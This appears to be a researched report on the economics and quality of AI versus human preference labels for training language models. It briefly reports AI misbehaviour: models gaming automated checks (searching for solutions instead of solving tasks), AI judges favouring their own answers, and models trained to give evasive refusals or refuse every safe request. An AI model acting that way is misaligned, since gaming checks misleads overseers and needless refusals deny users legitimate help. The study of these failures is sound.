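The mistakes shrink the margin by a factor of 2p − 1. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting half the margin takes four times as many. One label of accuracy p is therefore worth about (2p − 1)² clean labels, meaning labels without mistakes, and

$$\text{cost per clean-label equivalent}=\frac{\text{price per label}}{(2p-1)^2}$$

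A human label that is right 75% of the time is worth a quarter of a clean one, so at $0.67 per label, it costs $2.68 to match one clean label. An AI label that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16 of a clean one, so at $0.06 per label, the same match costs about $0.38. Human labels cost 11 times as much as AI labels before this adjustment and about 7 times as much after it.

| Accuracy | Labels needed to match one clean label | Cost at $0.01 per label | Cost at $0.06 | Cost at $0.67 |
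|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $67.00 |
| 60% | 25 | $0.25 | $1.50 | $16.75 |
| 65% | 11.1 | $0.11 | $0.67 | $7.44 |
| 70% | 6.3 | $0.06 | $0.38 | $4.19 |
| 75% | 4 | $0.04 | $0.24 | $2.68 |
| 80% | 2.8 | $0.03 | $0.17 | $1.86 |

Even counting label quality, AI labels are cheaper unless their accuracy is very low. At Lee's prices, an AI label stays cheaper than a 75%-accurate human label until its accuracy drops to about 57%. If an AI label costs a cent and a human label costs a dollar, the break-even accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

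The formula assumes that labeling mistakes are independent, equally likely to favor either answer, and equally common on every pair. It also assumes that careful readers would split almost evenly between the two answers. Where they would split 90 to 10, a 75%-accurate label is worth only about 0.11 of a clean one. The AI label also loses value, so the gap between the two labels hardly changes.

Accuracy is also hard to measure, because researchers usually have only human labels to compare with. If a person is right 75% of the time and a model 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 60% of pairs. An AI labeler that agrees with people only 60% or 65% of the time may therefore still be fairly accurate. Shared biases can also raise agreement without raising accuracy, for example when people and the model both favor the longer answer.

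### Mistakes that every label shares

An AI judge applies the same habits to every pair, so its mistakes don't cancel out as random ones do. For an estimate based on n labels,

$$\text{expected squared error}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+b^2$$

Here σ² is the random variation in a single label and b is the error that all the labels share. Buying more labels reduces only the first term.

Suppose a lab wants to know how often users prefer the shorter of two answers, and its AI judge favors length enough to put the figure 5 percentage points too low. The estimate would still be 5 points off after a million AI labels. One hundred judgments from randomly chosen users also have a typical error of about 5 points, and they cost $67 at Lee's price. Four hundred cost $268 and halve the error. Training a reward model takes far more than 400 human labels because it has to learn many such tendencies at once, but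 no number of biased AI labels would be enough.

Some shared mistakes are easy to fix. Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and found that the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for the smallest version. In those cases, the largest version nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest nearly always chose the second. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels this bias but doubles the price.

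Asking the same model again doesn't remove a bias toward length or style. In Banerjee's helpfulness data, an average of 92% of the judge's 32 votes on each pair matched the majority, so most of the extra votes repeated the first one. A second AI judge, used to evaluate the finished models, agreed with two human annotators on 66–78% of pairs, though the annotators agreed with each other on only 60% of summary pairs and 80% of helpfulness pairs. When Lee's team averaged over 16 of the model's rationales, agreement with people fell from 78% to 73–76%.

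Models may also favor their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges recognize and prefer text they generated, and later work that attributes the preference partly to the text's familiarity. A judge from another company could therefore share the bias if both models learned from similar material. A panel of judges from different model families helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. The same review cites a study in which such a panel, made up of small models, matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did.

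People share habits too. Human evaluators in Lee's study favored longer summaries, for example. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. A lab may want its chatbot to learn some human habits, since the chatbot's users are people, but it has much less reason to teach it another model's biases.

### What happened when AI labels replaced human ones

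Researchers call training on AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term Anthropic introduced with its Constitutional AI method in 2022. To test it directly, Lee and colleagues trained two sets of the smallest PaLM 2 models on existing pairs of answers, one with the original human labels and the other with labels from the largest PaLM 2. Only people judged the results.

| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
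|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels, they preferred the AI-label models 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The AI labels worked as well as human ones for these tasks, so adjusting for quality would not change the 11-fold price gap.

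Combining human and AI labels for summarization brought no improvement over human labels alone. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on both to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained only on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The team tried only one way of combining the labels and suggested that AI labels might work better as a first stage, followed by human comparisons of the improved model's answers.

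It is less clear why the AI labels did so well. Reward models trained on them predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 5 percentage points for summaries and 8 for helpful dialogue. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the largest. If agreement measured accuracy, the formula would make the smallest model's labels worth about a fifth as much as the largest's. Yet evaluators preferred the model trained on the smallest model's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the model trained on the largest's. The dataset of about 92,000 pairs may have been large enough for even weak labels to work.

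Another of Lee's experiments, however, shows that small improvements in labeling can matter. Better instructions raised the labeler's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

AI labels can also help a team decide how to spend money on human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) built 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI models with different instructions and examples. Their labels cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged. A single GPT-4 labeler agreed with people 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement among people, but its labels were unrealistically consistent and didn't properly reproduce the harm that too much optimization does in real training.

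Dubois's team therefore reversed 25% of the simulated labels at random. By the formula, this removes three-quarters of the information in each label, but it made the simulation behave more like training on human data. They then ranked eleven methods twice, once in the simulation and once using 10,000 pairs with human labels, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A university group could therefore spend a few dollars on AI labels to compare methods and pay for human labels only for the best one. The result supports using AI labels to choose a training method, which is easier than producing the best possible model.

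### More preferred but less satisfactory

Li and colleagues found that training a model on AI labels made its answers less likely to meet the basic requirements of a request, a failure that a preference test alone would have missed. They used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the labels, and asked people to evaluate it on 240 new prompts. Evaluators favored the trained model over the starting model, with a 58% win ratio. But the share of answers that met the basic requirements fell from 62.9% (151 prompts) to 58.3% (140 prompts), and with more training it fell to 54.6%.

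The labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5 labeled 78% of pairs correctly for open questions, but only 56% for math and 48% for multiple-choice questions. It tended to score detailed, polished answers higher even when they were wrong. The model trained on these labels learned to explain more, which improved answers that were already correct but also introduced false statements and faulty reasoning.

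The formula doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't account for mistakes that consistently reward the same features, as these did. By the formula, a label that is right 55.6% of the time is worth about one-eightieth of a clean one. At an eighth of a cent per label, the equivalent of one clean math label would appear to cost only about 10 cents. For multiple-choice questions, the labels were wrong slightly more often than right, so they weren't worth buying at any price.

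Li's team partly fixed the problem by having the AI labeler first check each final answer against a known correct one. Accuracy rose to 80% for math and 82% for multiple choice, while the cost per prompt increased only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. The new model satisfied evaluators on 65% of prompts and kept a 57% win ratio. The "hybrid" in the method's name refers to these stages of checking, since people didn't label any of the pairs. The fix requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for most advice or writing.

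GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models are far better at math. The experiment's more important lesson is about how to measure label quality, since a lab that asked only which answer people preferred would have concluded that the cheap labels worked.

### Spending the same amount on each

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of examples. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 AI ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had an AI judge compare each model's answers with reference answers. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, models trained on AI data did at least as well as those trained on human data.

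But the gains from AI data soon stopped. Most came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and one model got worse at $1,000. Its win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence tripled to 17.5%. Every AI example came from one small model and one judge, so later examples probably added little new information.

Models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on AI data, but they kept improving for longer. With 10,000 human examples, which cost $13,000, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than they had with any amount of AI data. The AI pipeline produced about as many examples for $100, so the best human data seems at least as good per example for this task. On summaries, the models never did as well with human data as with AI data. One model reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with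 a much smaller amount of AI data.

Mixtures of human and AI data bought with the $13,000 nearly always did worse than the better of the two pure datasets, and human data took between 95% and 99% of the money. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) likewise reports that a mixture with seven AI examples for every human one could make a reward model worse, although it used roughly even mixtures successfully.

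Banerjee's experiment doesn't isolate the value of a label. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so a dataset with better-written answers had an advantage however accurate its labels were. Some human datasets contained forum comments or answers from older chatbots. An AI judge also scored the results and may have favored AI-generated style. Lee's test is better evidence about labels because it put different labels on the same pairs and used human evaluators. Banerjee's experiment is more useful for judging what a small team gets for its money.

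A team can also reduce human labeling by having the reward model label part of the dataset. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's human labels. They used it to label the remaining pairs, kept the labels it assigned with high confidence, and trained it again. After several rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the human labels, and sometimes better. For 100,000 comparisons at $2.80 each, having humans label only 15% would cut the human labeling bill from $280,000 to $42,000. The filter removes pairs the model labels with low confidence, but it keeps confident errors caused by a bias the model has already learned.

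### A test with newer labels

The clearest recent comparison of label prices and results comes from classification, where labelers categorize one text at a time instead of choosing between two. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small language models to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, and GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth of a cent.

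Each classifier received a score from 0 to 1 that gave equal weight to hostile and other comments. One classifier scored 0.726 when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and 0.760 when trained on the same number of GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $4.10. Using GPT-5.2 to label nearly the whole collection of about 26,000 comments cost $28 and raised the score to 0.771. Three of the four classifiers tested did better with this larger AI-labeled set than with the human labels, and the fourth did worse.

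The team also tried active learning, in which people label only the comments the classifier would learn most from. This cut the cost of human labeling to $44 for 530 labels, but it didn't reliably beat choosing comments at random, and the $28 set of AI labels still did better on three classifiers.

When the instructions asked a single overall question, GPT-5.2 flagged far too many comments that complained about topics such as welfare. Splitting the task into two questions, whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively, corrected most of this. But for comments on border control, both AI models flagged comments as hostile at a rate about 50 percentage points higher than people did, whichever instructions the team used.

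Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2 labels. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on AI labels. Hakimi's team still used human labels for the test set and could not have found either problem without them.

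### AI judges against experts

In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI judges matched experts on some tasks and fell well short on others. They did well on research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), on professional questions with expert-written rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), and on emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They fell short of expert agreement on design advice in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026). *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that judges differed widely on research plans.

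| Task | AI judges' agreement with experts | Agreement between experts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 68% | 58% | 10 pairs |
| Professional answers, graded by rubric | Kappa 0.54–0.61 | Kappa 0.59 | 101 tasks |
| Emotional support | Kappa 0.63–0.72, with the average of two experts | Kappa 0.40–0.80 | 60 double-rated examples |
| Design advice | Kappa 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5) | Kappa 0.72 | Not stated |
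| Research plans | 50–75%, with the majority of three experts | Not stated | 100 plans |

In the emotional support test, the AI judges agreed with clinically trained raters more closely than ordinary people did. Ordinary people's kappa with those raters was 0.41–0.53. For that task, a lab that wanted clinical judgment would do better with an AI label than with a crowdworker's. But several of these samples are small. With only ten pairs of research reports, the plausible range for the AI judge's agreement is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

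The choice of AI judge can matter more than the number of judges. When judging research plans, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet only 50%. A majority vote of three AI judges reached 69%, worse than the best judge alone. A lab needs some expert labels to find out which model to trust on a new task.

The largest test is in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

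The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, agreement with the physicians averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy, while the physicians rated them lowest. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, so using a panel of different models did not correct for this bias here.

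Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67, so these correlations exaggerate small differences. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. OpenEvidence, whose product won, ran the survey, and only about 1% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The self-preference is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs as the physicians with the names hidden.

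### Where human labels still earn their price

Human labels are most valuable when a few can expose a mistake in a very large number of AI labels. Physicians in Feng's study took a median of 127 seconds per comparison. If they earned $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medicine, a lab would pay about $270 an hour, or $9.50 per comparison. For about $3,800, the lab could buy 400 comparisons, enough to estimate an AI judge's rate of agreement with physicians to within about 5 percentage points before using the judge to label 100,000 pairs for $1,000. Having physicians label all 100,000 would cost $950,000.

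People are also worth paying when a lab wants to know how opinions differ. The formula for clean labels assumes that each pair has a right answer, but *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts is often part of what a researcher should study. One doctor may prefer a cautious answer and another a direct one without either being wrong. An AI judge that gives the same verdict nearly every time would hide this disagreement, and its consistency would look like high label quality.

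For ordinary training data, Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data later. This fits Banerjee's finding that AI data helps most at the start and then levels off. Lambert also writes that people in the industry often see human data as a major advantage over competitors. No published study has tested which balance of the two works best across a broad range of tasks, so labs that still pay for large human datasets are relying on private results or on judgment.

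## Why did labs replace many human comparisons?

Cost is only part of the reason labs moved from human comparisons toward AI feedback. In their published explanations, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia all say they wanted to avoid waiting for human data, but only OpenAI and Nvidia also call it costly. For safety training, the potential savings were small by a large lab's standards. Labs also couldn't use AI labels, however cheap, until models judged answers well enough.

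### Anthropic replaced labels it already had

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harm. The Anthropic researchers wrote 16 short principles, most of them variations on avoiding harmful or unethical answers. The model used these principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, and the researchers then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, for each pair of new answers, a language model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle.

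People still judged helpfulness, while AI judged harmlessness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335.

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the method. They wanted to use AI to help supervise AI, to stop the chatbot from dodging sensitive questions, to state its training goals in a form people could read, and to experiment faster by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective". They did not list saving money as a reason, but they wrote elsewhere that AI supervision may be more efficient than human feedback, which could refer to money, time or both.

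The savings on this project were small. Anthropic already had human labels of harm from its earlier chatbot, and used them to train the models it compared with the new one. Buying 182,831 new labels would have cost about $238,000, based on Banerjee's team's estimate of $1.30 each. The problem with the old labels was that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, so the chatbot learned to give stock refusals.

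Crowdworkers judged the chatbot trained on AI labels to be more harmless than the one trained on human labels. But the comparison favored the AI-label method, because the evaluators were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, and the human training labels dated from before that instruction. New human labels that followed it might have closed part of the gap. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a lab can change a model's behavior by rewriting a few principles more strongly than the claim that AI recognizes harm better than people do.

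### OpenAI wanted rules it could update

Human safety data is "often costly and time-consuming" to collect and maintain, according to OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), and it goes out of date when the safety policy changes. In its own summary, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI calls rule-based rewards "faster and more cost-effective" and says it has used them since the launch of GPT-4.

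The method breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the results adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here each φ is a probability from the grading model and each w is a weight. To set the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers of specified kinds for each prompt, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. OpenAI therefore knew the right ranking in advance, and nobody had to judge the answers. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

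The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to test and improve the grading model's instructions. For the comparison model, OpenAI sent about 6,700 prompts to experienced annotators, who rated four answers to each, for a total of about 27,000 ratings, or 52 times as many. The difference in effort was smaller, because the researchers had to check every statement for each of their 518 answers.

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) | Unsafe public prompts handled safely |
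|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The first three columns come from OpenAI's researchers, who judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last comes from Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier. The model trained on rules had the highest combined score, which gives equal weight to avoiding forbidden content and answering safe requests. Even the model with no safety training had a higher combined score than the one trained on human ratings. But the model trained on human ratings was the safest, failing on 1.2% of the public prompts, compared with 4.8% for the model trained on rules. A lab that cared mainly about blocking dangerous answers could reasonably have preferred the human data.

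Much of the trouble with the human data came from OpenAI's instructions. The company had asked annotators for varied answers but hadn't said how often to include a bad refusal of a safe request. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, and the first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test. OpenAI fixed the dataset by inserting refusals from a list of about 50. When rating answers to people at risk of self-harm, some annotators also preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. A team using rules can correct such a mistake once and apply the correction to every answer, while a team using human ratings may have to discard data and collect it again.

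Collecting a full set of ratings again would cost about $60,000 if each prompt took an annotator 20 minutes at a billed rate of $27 an hour. That is roughly 0.01% of the $500 million OpenAI expected to spend on training data in a year. But it would also take 2,200 hours of work, or a week for 56 people, plus the time to train the model and discover the next mistake. For a policy that changes often, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the cost.

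The human safety ratings made up only about 1% of the data for OpenAI's reward model, so replacing them could have saved very little money on preference data. The percentage also provides a rare way to estimate how much data OpenAI had. If it is a share of prompts, the helpfulness data covered very roughly 660,000 prompts, about 20 times as many as OpenAI used for its reward model in 2022. Rounding alone means the true number could be anywhere from 450,000 to 1.3 million, and the 1% may instead be how often the safety ratings appeared in training.

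### Nvidia started from 20,000 human examples

Cost mattered more at Nvidia, which replaced far more human work. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls collecting high-quality human data "a time-consuming and costly endeavor". Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to train the model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. Half were for supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and half were the HelpSteer2 comparisons. Models generated over 98% of the training data for these stages.

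Nvidia's supervised data included about 800,000 programming examples. If programmers spent half an hour writing each one, the examples would cost $36 million. This assumes a billed rate of $90 an hour, based on the $60 that platforms typically advertise for coding work in 2026. Few teams would pay that much for one part of one model's training. Nvidia also had a legal reason to make its own data, since it found existing datasets with permissive licenses increasingly inadequate.

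Only ten thousand human comparisons made Nvidia's AI labels much better. Nvidia had first asked a general language model to judge pairs of answers written by other models. For later versions of the dataset, it switched to a reward model trained on the human comparisons. On a benchmark of pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time, while the general model was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

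Nvidia also used human work from other sources, which the figure of 20,000 leaves out. It took prompts from a million real conversations with chatbots, math problems from public training sets, and human-annotated question-and-answer data from another project. "Over 98% synthetic" is therefore the share of training examples that models generated, and doesn't measure how much Nvidia relied on human work.

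Meta was still collecting human comparisons that year. Most of those reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covered general English, and far fewer covered technical work. This is consistent with using people to judge conversation and software to check technical work, but it may only reflect what Meta's users ask for.

### Automatic checks in math and code

Some answers can be checked without a judge, at almost no cost per additional answer. Nvidia checked answers to math problems against known solutions, and used a short program to check whether answers followed instructions such as "write three paragraphs". It then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to make a comparison.

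Automated checks have become central to how labs train models since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, according to Barber and Denain. A model attempts a task many times, and a test or another model scores each attempt. People still create the tasks, which typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. A $2,000 task costs $31 per scored attempt if a model attempts it 64 times, more than ten times the price of an ordinary human comparison. After 640 attempts, it costs about $3 per attempt. A $200 task costs $3.13 per attempt after 64 attempts and 31 cents after 640.

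Buying cheaper tasks can cost a lab more overall. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, that a lab spends around $2,400 on compute for each task during training. A lab that saves $500 on a faulty task could waste nearly five times as much on compute, which gives labs a reason to spend more on human work.

Faults are common because models find ways to pass a check without solving the problem. In a programming task, a model might search for the solution online or look at later versions of the same code. Task builders need many rounds of testing to prevent this. A clumsy program can also pass the same test as an elegant one, so labs still need another way to judge quality.

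Automatic checks also let labs grade work that annotators can't judge reliably, so labs would have wanted them even if human labels had been free. For example, a program can check the final result of a difficult proof that an annotator can't follow.

### How a rubric spreads an expert's hour

Rubrics extend this approach to work that has no single correct answer, such as legal advice or a business plan. An expert writes the criteria once, and a model applies them to as many answers as the lab wants. If an expert billed at rate b spends h hours on the rubric and the model grades N answers at a cost of g each,

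$$\text{cost per graded answer} = \frac{b \times h}{N} + g$$

A lab pays about $1,350 for a math or science specialist to spend ten hours on a rubric, the same as it pays for 20 half-hour comparisons. The table uses an assumed cost of one cent per answer for the model's grading.

| Answers graded | Answers per expert hour | Cost per graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | $67.51 |
| 64 | 6.4 | $21.10 |
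| 1,000 | 100 | $1.36 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $0.15 |

Spread over 1,000 answers, a rubric costs less per answer than the $2.25 a lab might pay for a crowdworker's comparison, even though an expert set the standard. A rubric also stays useful longer than a comparison, because it doesn't depend on what the current model writes. It loses its value once the model meets nearly all the criteria. Barber and Denain heard that a lab might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

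The savings come with less variety, because all 1,000 answers respond to the same question, whereas 20 expert comparisons could cover 20 different ones. The grading model can also misapply a criterion, and it can't reward strengths or penalize mistakes that the expert didn't anticipate, though an expert reading two answers can notice them.

### Meta's discount for customers who share data

Another substitute is to learn from people who use the product. Some chatbots already ask users to choose between two answers. Meta now offers business customers and developers a large discount in return for training data. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page for one of its models, listed these prices per million tokens in September 2026:

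| | Standard | Contributor | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 | 92% |
| Repeated input | $0.15 | $0.002 | 99% |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | 95% |

Customers on the contributor plan allow Meta to train future models on their prompts and the model's answers, according to Meta's documentation page *Models*. LiteLLM's developer guide *Day 0 support* lists a limit of 100 requests a minute for these customers, compared with 3,000 on the standard plan.

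Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, calculated that Meta gives up about $1.24 per million tokens, assuming 30 tokens of input for each token of output. He treats this as the value Meta places on the data. But he leaves out the lower price for repeated input, which is common in coding sessions because the model keeps rereading the same files. If 90% of the input is repeated, Meta gives up about 37 cents per million tokens. Even that overstates the cost if many customers would never have paid full price.

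Either figure is far less than the few dollars one human comparison costs, but Meta gets records of real work instead of comparisons. These records may show that a user accepted an answer, corrected it or gave up. Someone has to turn those signals into training data, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or frustrated.

The customers who accept the offer may also be unusual. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, believes large companies deliberately choose more expensive plans to protect their data. If he is right, Meta would learn less from the businesses whose work it might most like to automate. The article also reports that Meta tried to record how its own employees used their computers, but paused the program in June after criticism. Meta therefore seems to want data that is hard to get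 by other means, as well as cheap data.

### Was cost the main reason?

Cost seems to have mattered most where a lab needed a very large amount of data, and least where it needed a modest amount that changed often. If human labels had been free but just as slow, OpenAI would probably still have written rules for safety, because it could update them without waiting for annotators. Anthropic would still have wanted to change its principles without collecting new labels. Nvidia, however, might have used far more than 20,000 human examples.

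The reasons labs publish are imperfect evidence of why they replaced human comparisons. Researchers may prefer to present a cheaper method as a scientific advance, and a paper doesn't record how executives set the budget. Speed and cost are also hard to separate, because labs pay researchers while they wait for labels.

Improvements in the models explain the timing of the switch better than prices do. Mu and colleagues tested how well graders of four sizes could judge whether simple statements about an answer were true. The smallest was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so if only price had mattered, labs could have switched years earlier. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. They expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to rival reward models trained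 on human labels.

That still falls short of claiming that models had outperformed annotators. Meta came closest to showing this in 2023, when it found that Llama 2's answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that people will need new ways to steer models whose abilities exceed their own. That is a reason to develop AI feedback whatever human labels cost, but it doesn't explain why a lab would stop asking people for judgments they can still make, such as which of two answers is ruder.

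Consistency was another reason, especially at OpenAI, where annotators filled gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. But a consistent grader repeats its errors, so OpenAI still needed its 518 hand-labeled answers.

Sparing people from disturbing material was a benefit, but probably not a main cause. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* presents it as a reason for Anthropic's method. Bai and colleagues mention it only near the end of their paper, where they write that labs may no longer need "an army" of people to provoke models into harmful answers. Their project still used tens of thousands of prompts that people had written for that purpose, and crowdworkers made 8,135 comparisons of harmlessness to test the results. The benefit still matters for people like the Kenyan workers who labeled violent and abusive text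 for OpenAI.

### Why did spending on human data keep rising?

Spending on human data rose from about $2 billion at the two largest vendors in 2024 to an estimated $4 billion to $7 billion across the industry in 2026. This is strong evidence that labs didn't replace people simply to reduce their total spending, which should then have fallen. Cost may still have played a narrower role if labs used cheap AI labels for routine judgments and spent the savings, and more, on harder work.

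Suppose a lab buys a million human comparisons a year at $2.80 each. It then has an AI judge make 80% of them at a cent each and orders 5,000 rubrics at $1,350 each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | $2.8 million | $560,000 |
| AI comparisons | – | $8,000 |
| Rubrics | – | $6.75 million |
| **Total** | **$2.8 million** | **$7.3 million** |

The lab buys 80% fewer human comparisons but spends 2.6 times as much. This can be sensible because a model can now apply an expert's criteria to thousands of answers, which makes each hour of the expert's time worth more to the lab.

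The large vendors have made a similar change, adding RL environments to the human-labeled data they sell. One founder told Barber and Denain that these vendors' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can quickly find enough people to build tasks. Some of those people attempt a task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it can be solved.

The public evidence shows AI making a larger share of the judgments in particular projects, but neither that nor rising budgets proves that labs buy fewer human comparisons than they used to. A lab that once relied only on people could make ten times as many judgments, give 80% of them to AI, and still need twice as many from people.

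## How do hybrid pipelines divide the work between people and models?

In hybrid labeling, a model labels most of the comparisons and people label the ones where their judgment should help most. In published tests, this approach matched or nearly matched full human labeling with people labeling 6% to 15% of the data. But the researchers reused labels from existing datasets instead of hiring annotators, and the most striking result depends on labels they had cleaned up first, so the savings in a real project are probably smaller.

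The simplest division is by subject. In Constitutional AI, for example, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness. Newer methods mostly decide for each pair of responses whether a person or a model should judge it.

### What can $10,000 buy?

Suppose a team has $10,000 to label 20,000 pairs of answers, and a human label costs $2 while an AI label costs one cent. Having people label every pair would cost $40,000, and having a model do it would cost $200. If the model labels everything first, the remaining $9,800 pays for people to relabel 4,900 pairs, or 24.5% of the total. Skipping the AI label on those pairs would save $49, enough for only 24 more human labels.

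The team then has to choose the 4,900 pairs. For pair i, let h be the chance that a person labels it correctly and a the chance that the model does. The expected number of correct labels is

$$\sum_{\text{all pairs}} a_i+\sum_{\text{pairs sent to people}}(h_i-a_i)$$

All human labels cost the same here, so the team should send people the pairs with the largest gap between h and a. The table assumes that the model is right on 75% of all pairs.

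| Pairs sent to people | Model's accuracy on them | People's accuracy on them | Wrong labels left | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5,000 | 75.0% |
| 4,900 at random | 75% | 90% | 4,265 | 78.7% |
| 4,900 that are hard only for the model | 50% | 90% | 3,040 | 84.8% |
| 4,900 that are hard for both | 50% | 60% | 4,510 | 77.5% |

Choosing well which pairs people label can more than double the benefit of their labels. But sending them the hardest pairs can be worse than choosing pairs at random, because people may struggle with those too. The team doesn't know h or a in advance, so each method has to estimate where people will do better than the model.

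### Predicting where people will help

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) predict which comparisons would gain most from a human label, then send those to people and the rest to a model. A router can learn to make this prediction only from pairs that both people and a model have labeled. If the team in the example had people label 1,000 random pairs for this purpose, it would use a fifth of its human labels before any targeting began, though those labels would still be useful for training.

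Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, avoid this expense by comparing models with one another. A small model predicts which answer a particular user would prefer, and three stronger models make the same prediction. If the small model is far from the stronger models' average, its label is probably wrong and a human label is worth buying. The researchers also consider whose preferences the AI labels represent badly:

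$$\text{priority}\approx\frac{s}{M}\times w\times(U+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here, s is the estimated error in the AI label, M is the number of comparisons per user, and w is any extra weight the team gives that user's group. U measures how accurately the labels represent the user so far, and ε is a small constant. Lower values of ρ favor poorly represented users more strongly. With the researchers' settings of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a user with U = 0.6 gets 2.7 times the priority of one with U = 0.8, all else being equal.

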